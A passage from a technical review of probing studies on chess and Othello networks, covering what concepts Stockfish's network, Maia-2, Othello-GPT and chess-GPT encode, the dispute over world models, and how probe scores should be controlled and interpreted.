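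Unlike AlphaZero's network, this one has no policy head and only evaluates positions, while a conventional search decides which positions to look at. It is also shallow. One linear layer processes the input, then one of eight small subnetworks, chosen by the number of pieces left, computes the evaluation. A shortcut carries values for each piece on each square straight from the input to the output.

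Pálsson and Björnsson computed the formula's concepts for 100,000 positions and fitted linear probes on the input and after the first hidden layer. The probes on the input are an important control because the input format already combines each piece's square with the king's. The researchers did not probe the eight subnetworks, where the information is more compressed and follows a different path in each phase of the game.

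Every concept was easier to decode after the first hidden layer than from the input. The probe score rose most for "winnable", where it more than quadrupled. Stockfish's formula uses this term to lower its evaluation of endgames that are hard to win, such as those with bishops on opposite colours. The score rose least for "space", which counts secure squares in the centre, and hardly changed there. Material was easy to decode in every phase of the game, and passed pawns became easier to decode as pieces left the board. Scores for king safety and threats were generally low.

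Pálsson and Björnsson also tried to predict the network's evaluation from the formula's 13 concepts, much as McGrath and colleagues had done for AlphaZero. They measured each concept's importance by its Shapley value, the average gain in $r^2$ from adding the concept to the prediction, taken over all combinations of the others. Material had a value of 0.41 for the network and 0.57 for the formula, winnable had 0.19 and 0.15, and king safety had 0.019 and 0.086. The network's 13 values add up to about 0.75, although the researchers report that the concepts explain less than half of the variation in its evaluation.

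The network seems to have its own measure of king safety, which agrees poorly with Stockfish's, so the low numbers do not mean that it ignores the king. Pálsson and Björnsson looked at positions where the network and the formula favoured opposite sides. The formula often exaggerated the danger from a rook or queen that could attack the king at once, while the network's evaluation was more realistic. The network also recognised forks, mating attacks and pawns likely to promote, without any search, which shows that a network can learn to detect such tactics without a policy head. Pálsson and Björnsson picked these examples by hand, so the evidence is informal. McGrath and colleagues also had to consider that AlphaZero might measure imbalance differently from Stockfish.

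### Networks that imitate people

Unlike AlphaZero and Stockfish, which were built to win, some chess networks are trained to predict the move that a person of a given rating would play, including mistakes. *Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* reports on probes of such networks at different skill levels. The probes could decode human concepts, and many concepts were easier to decode from networks that imitated stronger players. Simple concepts were clearest in early layers, and complex ones emerged in later layers. The researchers suggest that studying what these networks encode can help generate hypotheses about the information people use when they play.

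The quality of those hypotheses depends on what a network must represent to predict a weak player's move. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) trained a single network, *Maia-2*, on 169 million online games to predict the moves of players at all levels. It predicts the human move in about 53 per cent of positions, compared with at most 45 per cent for the versions of Leela they tested. A convolutional part first processes the board without the players' ratings, and transformer blocks then combine its output with the ratings. Activations from before these blocks can't depend on the ratings, so they serve as a built-in control.

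After the blocks, probes decoded Stockfish's overall evaluation more accurately at higher rating settings. Higher settings did not make it easier to decode the bishop pair or the chance to capture the opponent's queen, which Tang and colleagues regard as closer to the basic rules. Probes for the evaluation scored lower after the blocks than before them. Tang and colleagues suggest that the blocks may be adjusting for human imperfection.

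In *Playing Dumb* (November 2026), Jiao, Eilender and colleagues tested more directly whether Maia-2 encodes less chess knowledge when it imitates a weak player. They collected more than a million positions where the network predicts a blunder at low ratings and the best move at high ones. They then fitted linear probes for 172 yes-or-no concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, at 11 rating settings. Average accuracy was 96.0 per cent after the first transformer block and 95.9 per cent after the second. For a typical concept, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.57 percentage points across the rating settings, and probes fitted at one rating worked well at the others.

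Next, Jiao and colleagues retrained only the final linear layer, which converts activations into moves, making a separate version for each concept. At ratings below 1200, the share of positions where the network chose the best move rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. It still reached 80.0 per cent when they retrained the layer only on activations from the highest rating setting. The activations behind a predicted blunder therefore contained most of the information needed to find the best move. On positions that involved other concepts, the retrained layers mostly did worse than the original layer.

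These results are compatible with the earlier ones if skill affects the overall judgement of a position more than the detection of individual threats. Maia-2 is only weak evidence that the same is true of people. It uses the same weights for every rating, so it can detect a threat because this helps it predict strong players' moves, then leave that information unused when it predicts the moves of a beginner, who may not have seen the threat. A network trained only on beginners' games would be a better source of hypotheses about people, because detecting things that beginners miss would improve its predictions less. But it would still be trained to match players' moves, whatever their reasons, so only experiments with players could show whether a hypothesis is right.

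The same caution applies to a finding about Maia-3, a newer network of this kind. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, removed attention heads one at a time and measured how much each removal changed a move's score. When Litman raised the rating input from 700 to 2500, the average depth of the heads that mattered for a knight fork increased by 0.88 layers in the eight-layer network. Litman notes that stronger human players plan further ahead, but layers don't correspond to moves planned ahead, and the shift was no larger for checkmates in three moves than for checkmates in one.

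### Fading concepts in a chess transformer

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, Lomasov and colleagues probed a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. The network has 18 layers and takes as input a position in text notation followed by a candidate move. The researchers examined layers 2, 5, 10 and 15, using the activations for the network's preferred move.

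They took their labels from the Strategic Test Suite, 1,500 positions that experts had sorted by strategic theme. They used six themes: open files and diagonals, knight outposts (secure squares for a knight deep in enemy territory), control of the centre, pawn play in the centre, pawn advances on the kingside, and pawn advances on the queenside. They also had experts label 240 positions, 40 for each theme, from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-rank pieces at the start of the game so that memorised openings are of no use.

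Lomasov and colleagues tried three probes. Two were linear and used only the 1,024 activations at the move token, while the third was a small neural network that used every token. On standard chess, the best of the three was 77 to 86 per cent accurate, depending on the theme. These scores came mainly from the early layers, where accuracy reached 85 per cent. By layer 15, accuracy was typically between 50 and 65 per cent, compared with about 50 for guessing. They conclude that the deeper layers drift away from human concepts towards "alien representations".

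As with the concepts that fade in AlphaZero's later blocks, the network may have dropped the themes after using them, or kept them in a form that the probes miss. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, showed that a linear probe can miss information that a network holds. They trained a network to compress a chess position from 768 numbers to 32 and then reconstruct it. The reconstruction became almost perfect, so the 32 numbers had to contain the location of White's queen. Yet as training went on, a linear probe became worse at detecting from those numbers whether White had a queen. A neural-network probe reflected the information in them more accurately.

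Lomasov and colleagues' own neural probe also lost accuracy with depth, but this is poor evidence that the deeper layers had lost information about the themes. On standard chess, the probe scored 12 to 17 points below logistic regression, one of the linear probes, for every theme. It had access to all the activations that logistic regression used, and with suitable weights it could have made the same predictions. It evidently failed to use information that was there, perhaps because it had too few positions to learn from.

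The linear probes may instead score highly in the early layers because they can predict the theme from the move the network chose. The best move often reveals the theme, since a position that illustrates a kingside pawn advance will usually call for one. The probes read the token of the chosen move, which in the early layers probably still contains much information about the move itself. Predicting the theme this way would become harder as later layers turned the move into an evaluation. Lomasov and colleagues could have tested this by probing the raw input or an untrained network, but they reported neither test.

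When they fitted probes to standard chess and tested them on Chess960, accuracy fell for every theme and every probe. They interpret this as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns. They summarise the drop as 10 to 20 per cent, but their full results show drops of between 1.5 and 11.7 percentage points. These figures are imprecise because there were only 40 positions per theme. If a test used 40 positions with a theme and 40 without, an accuracy of 72 per cent would have a margin of error of about 10 points. The drop is consistent, but it has several possible causes. The probes may have learned features peculiar to the standard positions, and different experts may have applied the themes differently. Fitting probes on Chess960 alone did not restore the accuracy, but so few examples could hardly have been enough to fit a good probe with 1,024 weights.

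The fade also doesn't occur in every network. Jiao and colleagues could decode their 172 concepts almost perfectly from the Maia-2 activations that feed directly into the choice of move. This makes a general conflict between strong play and human concepts less likely, but it doesn't refute the result for the larger network, because their concepts are simpler and Maia-2 has only two transformer blocks. The probes can't show whether the larger network discards the concepts or re-encodes them.

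The depths in the table below are not directly comparable, because the networks differ in design and the researchers defined their concepts differently.

| Study | Network | Source of labels | Control or comparison | Where concepts are clearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGrath and colleagues | AlphaZero (chess) | Stockfish's formula and handwritten functions | Raw input, untrained network, random labels | Many level off around block 10 of 20; some then fade |
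| Tomlin and colleagues | Two Go networks | Board rules for 4 patterns; 30 words in comments | Raw board, untrained network, 60 ordinary words | Patterns early, words in middle to late layers |
| Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) | Stockfish 14.1's evaluation network | Stockfish's formula | Raw input | After the first hidden layer, the deepest they probed |
| *Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* | Networks that imitate human players | Human chess concepts | Different levels of imitated skill | Simple concepts early, complex ones later |
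| Tang and colleagues | Maia-2 | Stockfish's formula and yes-or-no concepts | Activations from before the ratings enter | Evaluation concepts before the transformer blocks |
| Jiao and colleagues | Maia-2 | 172 yes-or-no functions | Same positions at 11 rating settings | Equally clear after both transformer blocks |
| Lomasov and colleagues | Transformer with 270 million parameters | Positions that experts sorted by theme | Chess960 positions; no raw input or untrained network | Layers 2 to 5 of 18 |

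## The board inside networks that read only moves

AlphaZero, Leela and Stockfish's network all receive the position as input, so nobody needs a probe to check whether they have that information. Othello-GPT receives only a list of moves, such as C5, C6, E3. It has to infer from these that there is a white disc on D5, so even the contents of a single square are a concept worth probing for.

### Othello-GPT

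A game of Othello starts with two black and two white discs on the four centre squares, and Black moves first. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so its colour depends on the order of the earlier moves as well as on which squares the players have used.

Li and colleagues gave the network 8 layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers for each move. They trained a synthetic version, which most later studies use, on random legal games, and a championship version on about 110,000 games between human players. The synthetic version's most probable next move was illegal in only 0.01 per cent of cases, compared with 5.17 per cent for the championship version and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain the synthetic version's accuracy. When the team trained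 another copy without the quarter of the game tree that opens with C5, its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

To look for the board, the team then fitted a probe for each square that classified it as black, white or empty from the activations at the latest move. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20 per cent, compared with about 27 per cent on an untrained network, so training seemed to have added little. A nonlinear probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer, got only 1.7 per cent of squares wrong at layer 7. On the untrained network it got more than 25 per cent wrong, which suggests that the probe wasn't simply working out the board from the moves by itself. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board in a nonlinear form.

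To find out whether the network uses this information, they edited it. Suppose there is a white disc on E6 and the researchers want to know what the network would predict if the disc were black. They change the activations $x$ in small steps that bring the probe $p$ closer to reporting the edited board $B'$:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\partial L(p(x), B')}{\partial x},$$

where $L$ measures how far the probe's answer is from $B'$ and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. They repeat the edit in every layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers would otherwise pick up the original board again from activations that the edit had missed. Then they compare predictions with the rules. If the edited board has nine legal moves, they take the network's nine most probable moves and count both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

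Across 1,000 positions, the unedited network averaged 2.68 such errors measured against the edited board, and the edit reduced this to 0.12. On a further 1,000 edited boards that no legal game can produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Those boards can't have appeared in Othello-GPT's training data, so the edits did more than switch it to a game it had memorised.

Repeating the edit for every square shows which squares a prediction depends on. In the synthetic version, these were almost always the squares that made the move legal. In the championship version, many other squares mattered too, which makes sense for a network that imitates people who are trying to win.

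### Mine and theirs

The linear probes had failed because of their labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) still used a linear probe, but they replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" for the discs of the player whose turn it is and "theirs" for the opponent's discs, and kept "empty". Accuracy rose from 75.0 to 99.6 per cent, slightly higher than the 98.7 per cent of the best nonlinear probe for colours.

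The opening moves show why the labels matter. At the start, Black has discs on D4 and E5, and White has discs on D5 and E4. Black plays C5 and traps the disc on D5 between C5 and E5. White replies with C6 and traps the same disc along the diagonal between C6 and E4. This is what happens to D5:

| Moment | Disc on D5 | Player to move | Relative label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the game | white | Black | theirs |
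| After Black plays C5 | black | White | theirs |
| After White plays C6 | white | Black | theirs |

The colour changes with each move, while the relative label stays the same. If White replies with E6 instead, the disc on D5 stays black, but its label changes to "mine" because it is now Black's turn.

Suppose the activations contain one direction for ownership, with $r = 1$ for "mine" and $r = -1$ for "theirs", and another for the turn, with $t = 1$ if Black is to move and $t = -1$ if White is. The disc is black exactly when the product $rt$ is 1. A linear probe for colour has to find weights for which

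$$w_1 r + w_2 t + w_0$$

is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. For a black disc, $(r, t)$ is either $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, -1)$. Adding the probe's two scores gives $2w_0$, so $w_0$ must be positive. For a white disc, the pairs are $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, and the same addition requires $w_0$ to be negative. No weights can satisfy both conditions. The activations contain everything needed to determine the colour, and yet a linear probe can't read it from these two directions. A small neural network can compute the product, which would explain why Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes worked.

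It would also explain the score of 75 per cent. Around 53 per cent of the squares in Li and colleagues' data are empty. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be correct on about 76 per cent of squares.

A failed probe may therefore mean that the researcher tested for the wrong concept. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. A person would naturally label Othello pieces black or white, but the rules are the same for both players, so a network that labels pieces as the current player's or the opponent's can use one set of rules for both. Similarly, for some of the pawn concepts that McGrath and colleagues could barely decode from AlphaZero, the network may represent a closely related concept that nobody has thought to define.

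If researchers try enough labels, one will eventually fit, so the new labels need independent support. Nanda and colleagues found such support in attention heads that attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others that attend only to the opponent's. The labels also made editing much simpler. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, they added the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream in each layer, without any gradient steps. This reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as with the nonlinear method. Erasing a disc reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02.

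Nanda and colleagues also used linear directions to trace where parts of the board come from. First-layer attention heads pass on which squares the players have already used, and right after these heads a probe could tell empty from occupied squares with 98.9 per cent accuracy. This part of the board takes little computation because, as Li and colleagues had noted, whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the move list. A 2026 audit compared the Othello probes with a baseline that uses only the input. Who owns a disc is harder to compute because it depends on every capture along the way. Nanda and colleagues also found a direction that marks the discs that the latest move flipped. When they subtracted it for one flipped disc, errors relative to the board without that flip fell from 1.69 to 0.49.

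*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) is mainly about single units, but it also tests whether the network keeps a second copy of the board. The researchers fitted probes after layer 5, removed the probes' directions from the activations and fitted new probes to what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4 to 33 per cent, which they regard as chance level for three labels. This is strong evidence against a second linear copy in that layer, though a nonlinear one could have survived. The 33 per cent figure is odd, because always answering "empty" should score higher over a whole game unless the test set contains equal numbers of each label.

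The network apparently has more than one way to arrive at a legal move, and at least one of them uses its internal board. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where probes first got all 64 squares right with the layer where the network's own output stage, applied early, first produced the correct set of legal moves. If the network always worked out the board before the moves, the board should come first. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves sometimes came first, and this happened more often towards the end. Late in the game, there are few empty squares left and a larger share of them are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. Edits to the internal board still worked in this phase, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

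### Chess from game records

These results come from the version of Othello-GPT trained on synthetic games. Karvonen reports that Nanda and colleagues had poor results with the same techniques on a network trained on human games. He suspected that the human data set was too small, and tested this with chess, for which there are far more recorded games. His data set contains about 120 times as many games as the Othello championship set.

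He trained networks with 8 and 16 layers. The larger one made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time and won 64 per cent of its games against the weakest setting of Stockfish 16, roughly 1300 Elo. Each of 100 sampled games had diverged from every game in the training data by the tenth turn, so the network was not simply repeating games it had memorized.

For each square, a linear probe had to choose among 13 possibilities: empty, or one of six types of piece in either colour. Like Nanda and colleagues, Karvonen fitted separate probes for White's moves and Black's moves. With the turn fixed, a piece's colour determines whether it is "mine" or "theirs", so the problem with colours disappears. The best probes classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, compared with about 75 per cent for an untrained network. Accuracy peaked at layer 6 in the 8-layer network, but reached a similar level only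 at layer 12 in the 16-layer network. So a deeper network doesn't necessarily work out the board in its early layers and use the rest to choose a move.

Karvonen then deleted pieces from the network's internal representation of the board. If the network was about to move a pawn from c2, for example, he subtracted the direction for "my pawn on c2" from the residual stream, left the game record unchanged, and sampled five new moves. In the larger network, the edit raised the share of moves that were legal on the board without the piece from 40.5 to 92.0 per cent. The illegal moves made without the edit were mostly moves of the missing piece. The method is less precise than in Othello. In one example, the deleted pawn disappeared from the probe's output, but the other pawns also became less distinct.

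Because people played these games, the network can also benefit from information about who is playing. A weak player and a strong one will often choose different moves in the same position. Karvonen fitted a linear probe to distinguish games by players rated below 1550 from games by players rated above 2050. It was right 90.5 per cent of the time, compared with 69.3 per cent for an untrained network. To test whether this estimate affects play, he averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players, and added the resulting skill vector to the network:

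| Starting position for the 16-layer network | Wins, unchanged | Wins, skill vector added | Wins, skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The drop after subtraction is weak evidence on its own, since many kinds of damage would make a network play worse, although Karvonen checked that at least 98 per cent of its moves were still legal. The rise from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent is stronger evidence. Karvonen suggests that after 20 random moves the network predicts moves as if both players were weak, and that the vector corrects this estimate. The gain in ordinary games is small, perhaps because the average player in the training data was already better than the network. The vector may not isolate skill. Strong players' games also differ from weak players' games in other ways, such as the choice of opening and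 how orderly the position looks, and the difference between the two averages includes all of them.

Like Maia-2, the network can hold chess knowledge that it doesn't use when it predicts a weak player's moves, but it has to estimate the players' skill from the moves alone.

### The dispute over world models

Li and colleagues described Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board as a small world model, and the term has caused much of the later argument. In reinforcement learning, a world model usually predicts what will happen after an action. In the Othello debate, it usually means an internal representation of the current state of whatever produced the data, in this case the board. People also disagree about whether such a representation is enough to count as a world model, or whether the network's behaviour also has to be consistent with it.

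Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, test models' behaviour. They object to judging a model by how often its next move is legal. Their example is a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the columns are 1,000 squares high, a program that picks a column at random will name a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, although it has no information about the grid. Two positions may allow the same next move and differ only in the moves they allow much later.

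They therefore compare longer continuations. In their compression test, they take two different games that lead to the same board and sample up to 30 continuations from the network after one of them. The network fails if it gives any move in those continuations a probability of 1 per cent or less after the other game. The distinction test uses two different boards and measures how well the network separates continuations that are legal on one board but not on the other. It reports precision, the share of the network's distinctions that are correct, and recall, the share of the real distinctions that the network makes.

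| Network | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship Othello-GPT | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic Othello-GPT | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The synthetic version, in which Nanda and colleagues found a linear board, passes almost perfectly. The championship version fails completely on compression. Vafa and colleagues also sometimes replaced the network's chosen move with another legal one and let it continue. With a 1 per cent chance of replacement at each move, only 66 per cent of the championship version's games stayed legal throughout. With a 10 per cent chance, 5 per cent did. At least 96 per cent of the synthetic version's games stayed legal in every such test.

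The test itself may partly explain the championship version's compression score. Its boards came from simulated random games, which are very different from the games the network trained on. A network that imitates strong players will also give some legal but terrible moves a probability below 1 per cent, and the test counts those moves as ones the network predicts are illegal. Different predictions for the same board can also be correct if the order of the moves contains information about how strong the players are, as it does in Karvonen's chess games. None of this explains the illegal moves after a forced change, which show that the championship version tracks the board poorly once a game becomes unfamiliar.

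A different objection concerns the synthetic version itself. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) argued that the network relies on many local rules rather than one general procedure. For example, a hypothetical rule might mark D4 as flipped whenever the latest move was B4 and the opponent's discs were on C4 and D4, but not cover the same pattern elsewhere on the board. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, describe one mechanism from this work, in which a neuron becomes active after a move traps discs, and then updates the network's representation of the board so that those discs change sides. Other researchers have since catalogued rule-based neurons in the same network.

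Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. With the full synthetic data set, each model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1 per cent of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent. It was above 20 per cent for every model trained on the championship games. Pretraining on ordinary text did not help much and often made the results worse.

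Yuan and Søgaard compared the models' internal representations by learning a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to another's and measuring how similar the two sets were after mapping. The similarities ranged from 69 to 97 per cent, and Yuan and Søgaard conclude that the models learned much the same features of the board. They consider this more direct evidence for a world model than probes provide.

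The results support a weaker conclusion. The models compared had trained on only 20,000 games. On synthetic data, models at that stage still predicted illegal moves 27 to 38 per cent of the time, so their activations can be similar without containing an accurate board. Two models' activations may also be similar because both record the same moves.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, try to settle what the term means. They split a network into an early part $f_1$ and a later part $f_2$. Let $w$ be the state of the world, $\alpha(w)$ the data that the network receives about it, and $\varphi(w)$ a simplified description of that state. The network contains a world model if some simple function $g$, such as a linear probe, recovers the description from the activations:

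$$g\big(f_1(\alpha(w))\big) = \varphi(w).$$

In Othello-GPT, $\alpha(w)$ is the list of moves and $\varphi(w)$ is the board in terms of "mine", "theirs" and "empty". To exclude trivial cases, the model counts as learned only if no equally simple function recovers the description from the input, and as emergent only if none recovers it from the output. It is causal if it helps determine some aspect of the network's output. A description of which squares are empty doesn't count as learned, since a linear function of the moves gives it, but ownership is a much better candidate.

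This definition deliberately leaves out performance. A program could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg see no point in saying that it has a model of the game. They also allow for approximate matches and accept that a network may combine a world model with brittle heuristics. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, similarly expect sophisticated and crude mechanisms to coexist in language models.

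Most of the claims in the dispute are therefore compatible. The synthetic Othello-GPT has a board that researchers can read and edit, and it may well compute that board with hundreds of local rules. Those rules count against the stronger claims that the network has learned a single general procedure for captures or that every prediction goes through the board. Vafa and colleagues' worst Othello results concern another network, whose board is also harder to decode. Li and colleagues' best nonlinear probes had an error rate of 9.4 per cent on that network. But a good probe score does not imply coherent behaviour. Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on shortest routes through Manhattan. A probe recovered the current intersection 91 per cent of the time, yet the network scored only 0.10 on compression.

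### Several games in one network

A network that learns two games with different rules could represent the board separately for each game or in the same way for both. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks of Othello-GPT's size on pairs of games. In the variant NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. In DelFlank, trapped discs disappear, and a player may move to any empty square next to one of their own discs. A third variant, Iago, has the normal rules but a scrambled vocabulary, so the word for one square refers to another.

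In the networks that had learned two sets of rules, the probe directions for standard Othello and NoMidFlip were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in the early and late layers (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). For DelFlank, the similarity was about 0.67. Even so, when the team edited the network's internal board in one game using the other game's directions, the edits worked nearly as well as with the game's own. This is better evidence of a shared board than similarity alone, because it shows that the later layers respond to both sets of directions in much the same way.

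Iago's directions, by contrast, had a similarity of only 0.03 to those for standard Othello, no better than chance. But after the team rotated one set to fit the other, the similarity rose to 0.98, while randomised directions reached only 0.68. The team also fitted a single rotation to the activations of all layers. Applying it to a standard game at any layer but the last made the network predict the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly. The two boards have the same internal geometry, so the representation doesn't depend on which word stands for which square. But the directions themselves differ, and a probe for one game would fail on the other without the rotation. The baseline of 0.68 is also a reason for caution about Yuan and Søgaard's similarities, since fitting a map can produce a high score by itself.

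Some move lists are legal in two games but lead to different boards. Chawla and colleagues found a mechanism in the network's middle layers that carries information about which game is being played. Steering this mechanism changed which game's rules the network applied to such a list, while a matched control did not.

### Structure among the directions

A linear probe for the whole board uses 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three labels. It treats "mine on D5" and "mine on D6" as unrelated, although they share a label and the squares are neighbours. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe from shared parts. It learns a vector $\mathbf{r}_s$ for each square and a vector $\mathbf{f}_c$ for each label, and a linear map turns the activations into a matrix $\mathbf{B}$.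 The score for label $c$ on square $s$ is

$$\ell_{s,c} = \mathbf{r}_s^\top \mathbf{B}\,\mathbf{f}_c.$$

This probe still reached 99 per cent accuracy with 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304. Ordinary linear probes compressed to the same size by a standard method reached only 85 per cent, so its accuracy at this size depends on the division into squares and labels. Edits based on the new probe also reduced errors to nearly zero.

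The probe's design does not specify which squares are adjacent, but about 60 per cent of the nearest neighbours among the square vectors are neighbours on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explains 54 per cent of the variation in how similar their vectors are. The figure was 24 per cent for a probe trained on random codes for the same positions, and 3 per cent for one trained on boards with random contents. Some of the geometry therefore comes from the games, but a good part comes from Othello-GPT. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg show that the network's directions fit this structure, but do not claim that it computes with such products. A researcher has to think of the structure before testing for it, just as someone had to think of "mine" and "theirs".

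### Detecting rule violations

Cao and colleagues looked for the rules of the game, rather than the state of the board, in the activations of the synthetic Othello-GPT by studying illegal moves. They distinguished moves to an occupied square, moves to an empty square that trap no discs, and moves that would be legal only if it were the opponent's turn. The total probability that the network gives to illegal moves rises during the game to a peak of 7.1 per cent at move 58. This is compatible with the much lower error rate that Li and colleagues measured, because they counted only the most probable move.

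Linear probes could separate legal from illegal moves and also tell the three kinds of violation apart. Cao and colleagues then tried to detect violations without any labelled examples of them. They measured how far the activations after layer 5 move from one turn to the next,

$$d_t = \|\mathbf{z}_t - \mathbf{z}_{t-1}\|_2,$$

and compared each step with the usual length at that point in legal games. Their detector looks for a place where the steps become unusually short, by comparing the four steps from a given move onwards with the four before it. It scored an AUC of about 0.68 for illegal moves in general, where guessing scores 0.5. Moves that trap nothing were easier to detect, at 0.76, than moves to occupied squares, at 0.60. Running the detector on the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of the raw activations raised the overall score to about 0.75, for the best of eight designs.

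The scores for legal and illegal moves still overlap heavily, and the detector needs the next three moves to classify the current one. Cao and colleagues did not edit the activations to test whether shorter steps affect the network's predictions. So the evidence that Othello-GPT uses its board is much stronger than the evidence about how it represents the rules.

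## What a probe score can and cannot show

### Answers already in the input

A high probe score does not always mean that the network has computed what the probe reads out. Karvonen and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned features, to reconstruct the board from the activations after the first layer of a language model trained on chess records. The reconstruction had an F1 score of 0.52 (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1), although linear probes find very little information about the board at that layer. When the team stopped counting pieces on their starting squares, the score fell to 0.01. Few pieces have moved early in a game, so anyone who knows how far into the record a character comes can guess most of the board. In a similar test, the F1 score of the team's linear probe fell only from 0.99 to 0.98,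 so that probe did not depend on this shortcut.

In a sense, the input always gives the answer away. Let $C$ be a concept, $X$ the position and $Z$ the activations of some layer. The network computes $Z$ from $X$ alone, so the data-processing inequality applies:

$$I(C; Z) \le I(C; X),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, drew a radical conclusion from this for language models. If two different inputs never produce exactly the same activations, $Z$ contains just as much information as $X$, and a powerful enough probe could read any property of the input from any layer. By the same argument, even an untrained chess network could hold the answer to whether White has a forced win, because the position determines it.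 McGrath and colleagues make a comparison with an encrypted image, which contains as much information as the original but is much harder to understand. A probe is useful for measuring how easy a concept is to extract, and that requires a standard of comparison.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed one such standard. They studied probes that identify each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of the language model ELMo. For their control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

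| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the large neural network can memorise almost any labelling, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). A plot of raw scores by depth, like those for AlphaZero, could mislead in the same way.

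McGrath and colleagues used a weaker control than this. They labelled every position with a new random number, and no test position was in the training set, so memorising labels couldn't help and every probe was bound to score about zero. A closer equivalent in chess would be to give each of the 64 squares a random label and train the probe to predict the label of the square White's king is on. These labels would recur in new positions, so a probe could memorise them.

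The king example also illustrates an objection in *Probing via Prompting* (2022). Control tasks rest on the assumption that success can come only from the probe, but the activations may make the labels easy to learn. A chess network obviously contains the king's location, so a linear probe could do very well on this control without being especially powerful. As Barez and colleagues explain, researchers can't tell what a probe with low selectivity has exploited. Low selectivity therefore doesn't prove that a concept is missing.

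### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares probes with predictors that never see the activations. The researcher first chooses some simple information about the input, $O$, that should not count as evidence of the computation in question. If $T$ is the concept and $I$ now stands for the whole input, the two reference points are

$$\rho_O^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad \rho_I^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}.$$

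The floor, $\rho_O^2$, is the best $r^2$ that any predictor could achieve from the simple information. The ceiling, $\rho_I^2$, is the best that any could achieve from the whole input. Garg calls the gap between them the headroom, and measures how much of it a probe with score $R_H^2$ recovers:

$$U_H = \frac{R_H^2 - \rho_O^2}{\rho_I^2 - \rho_O^2}.$$

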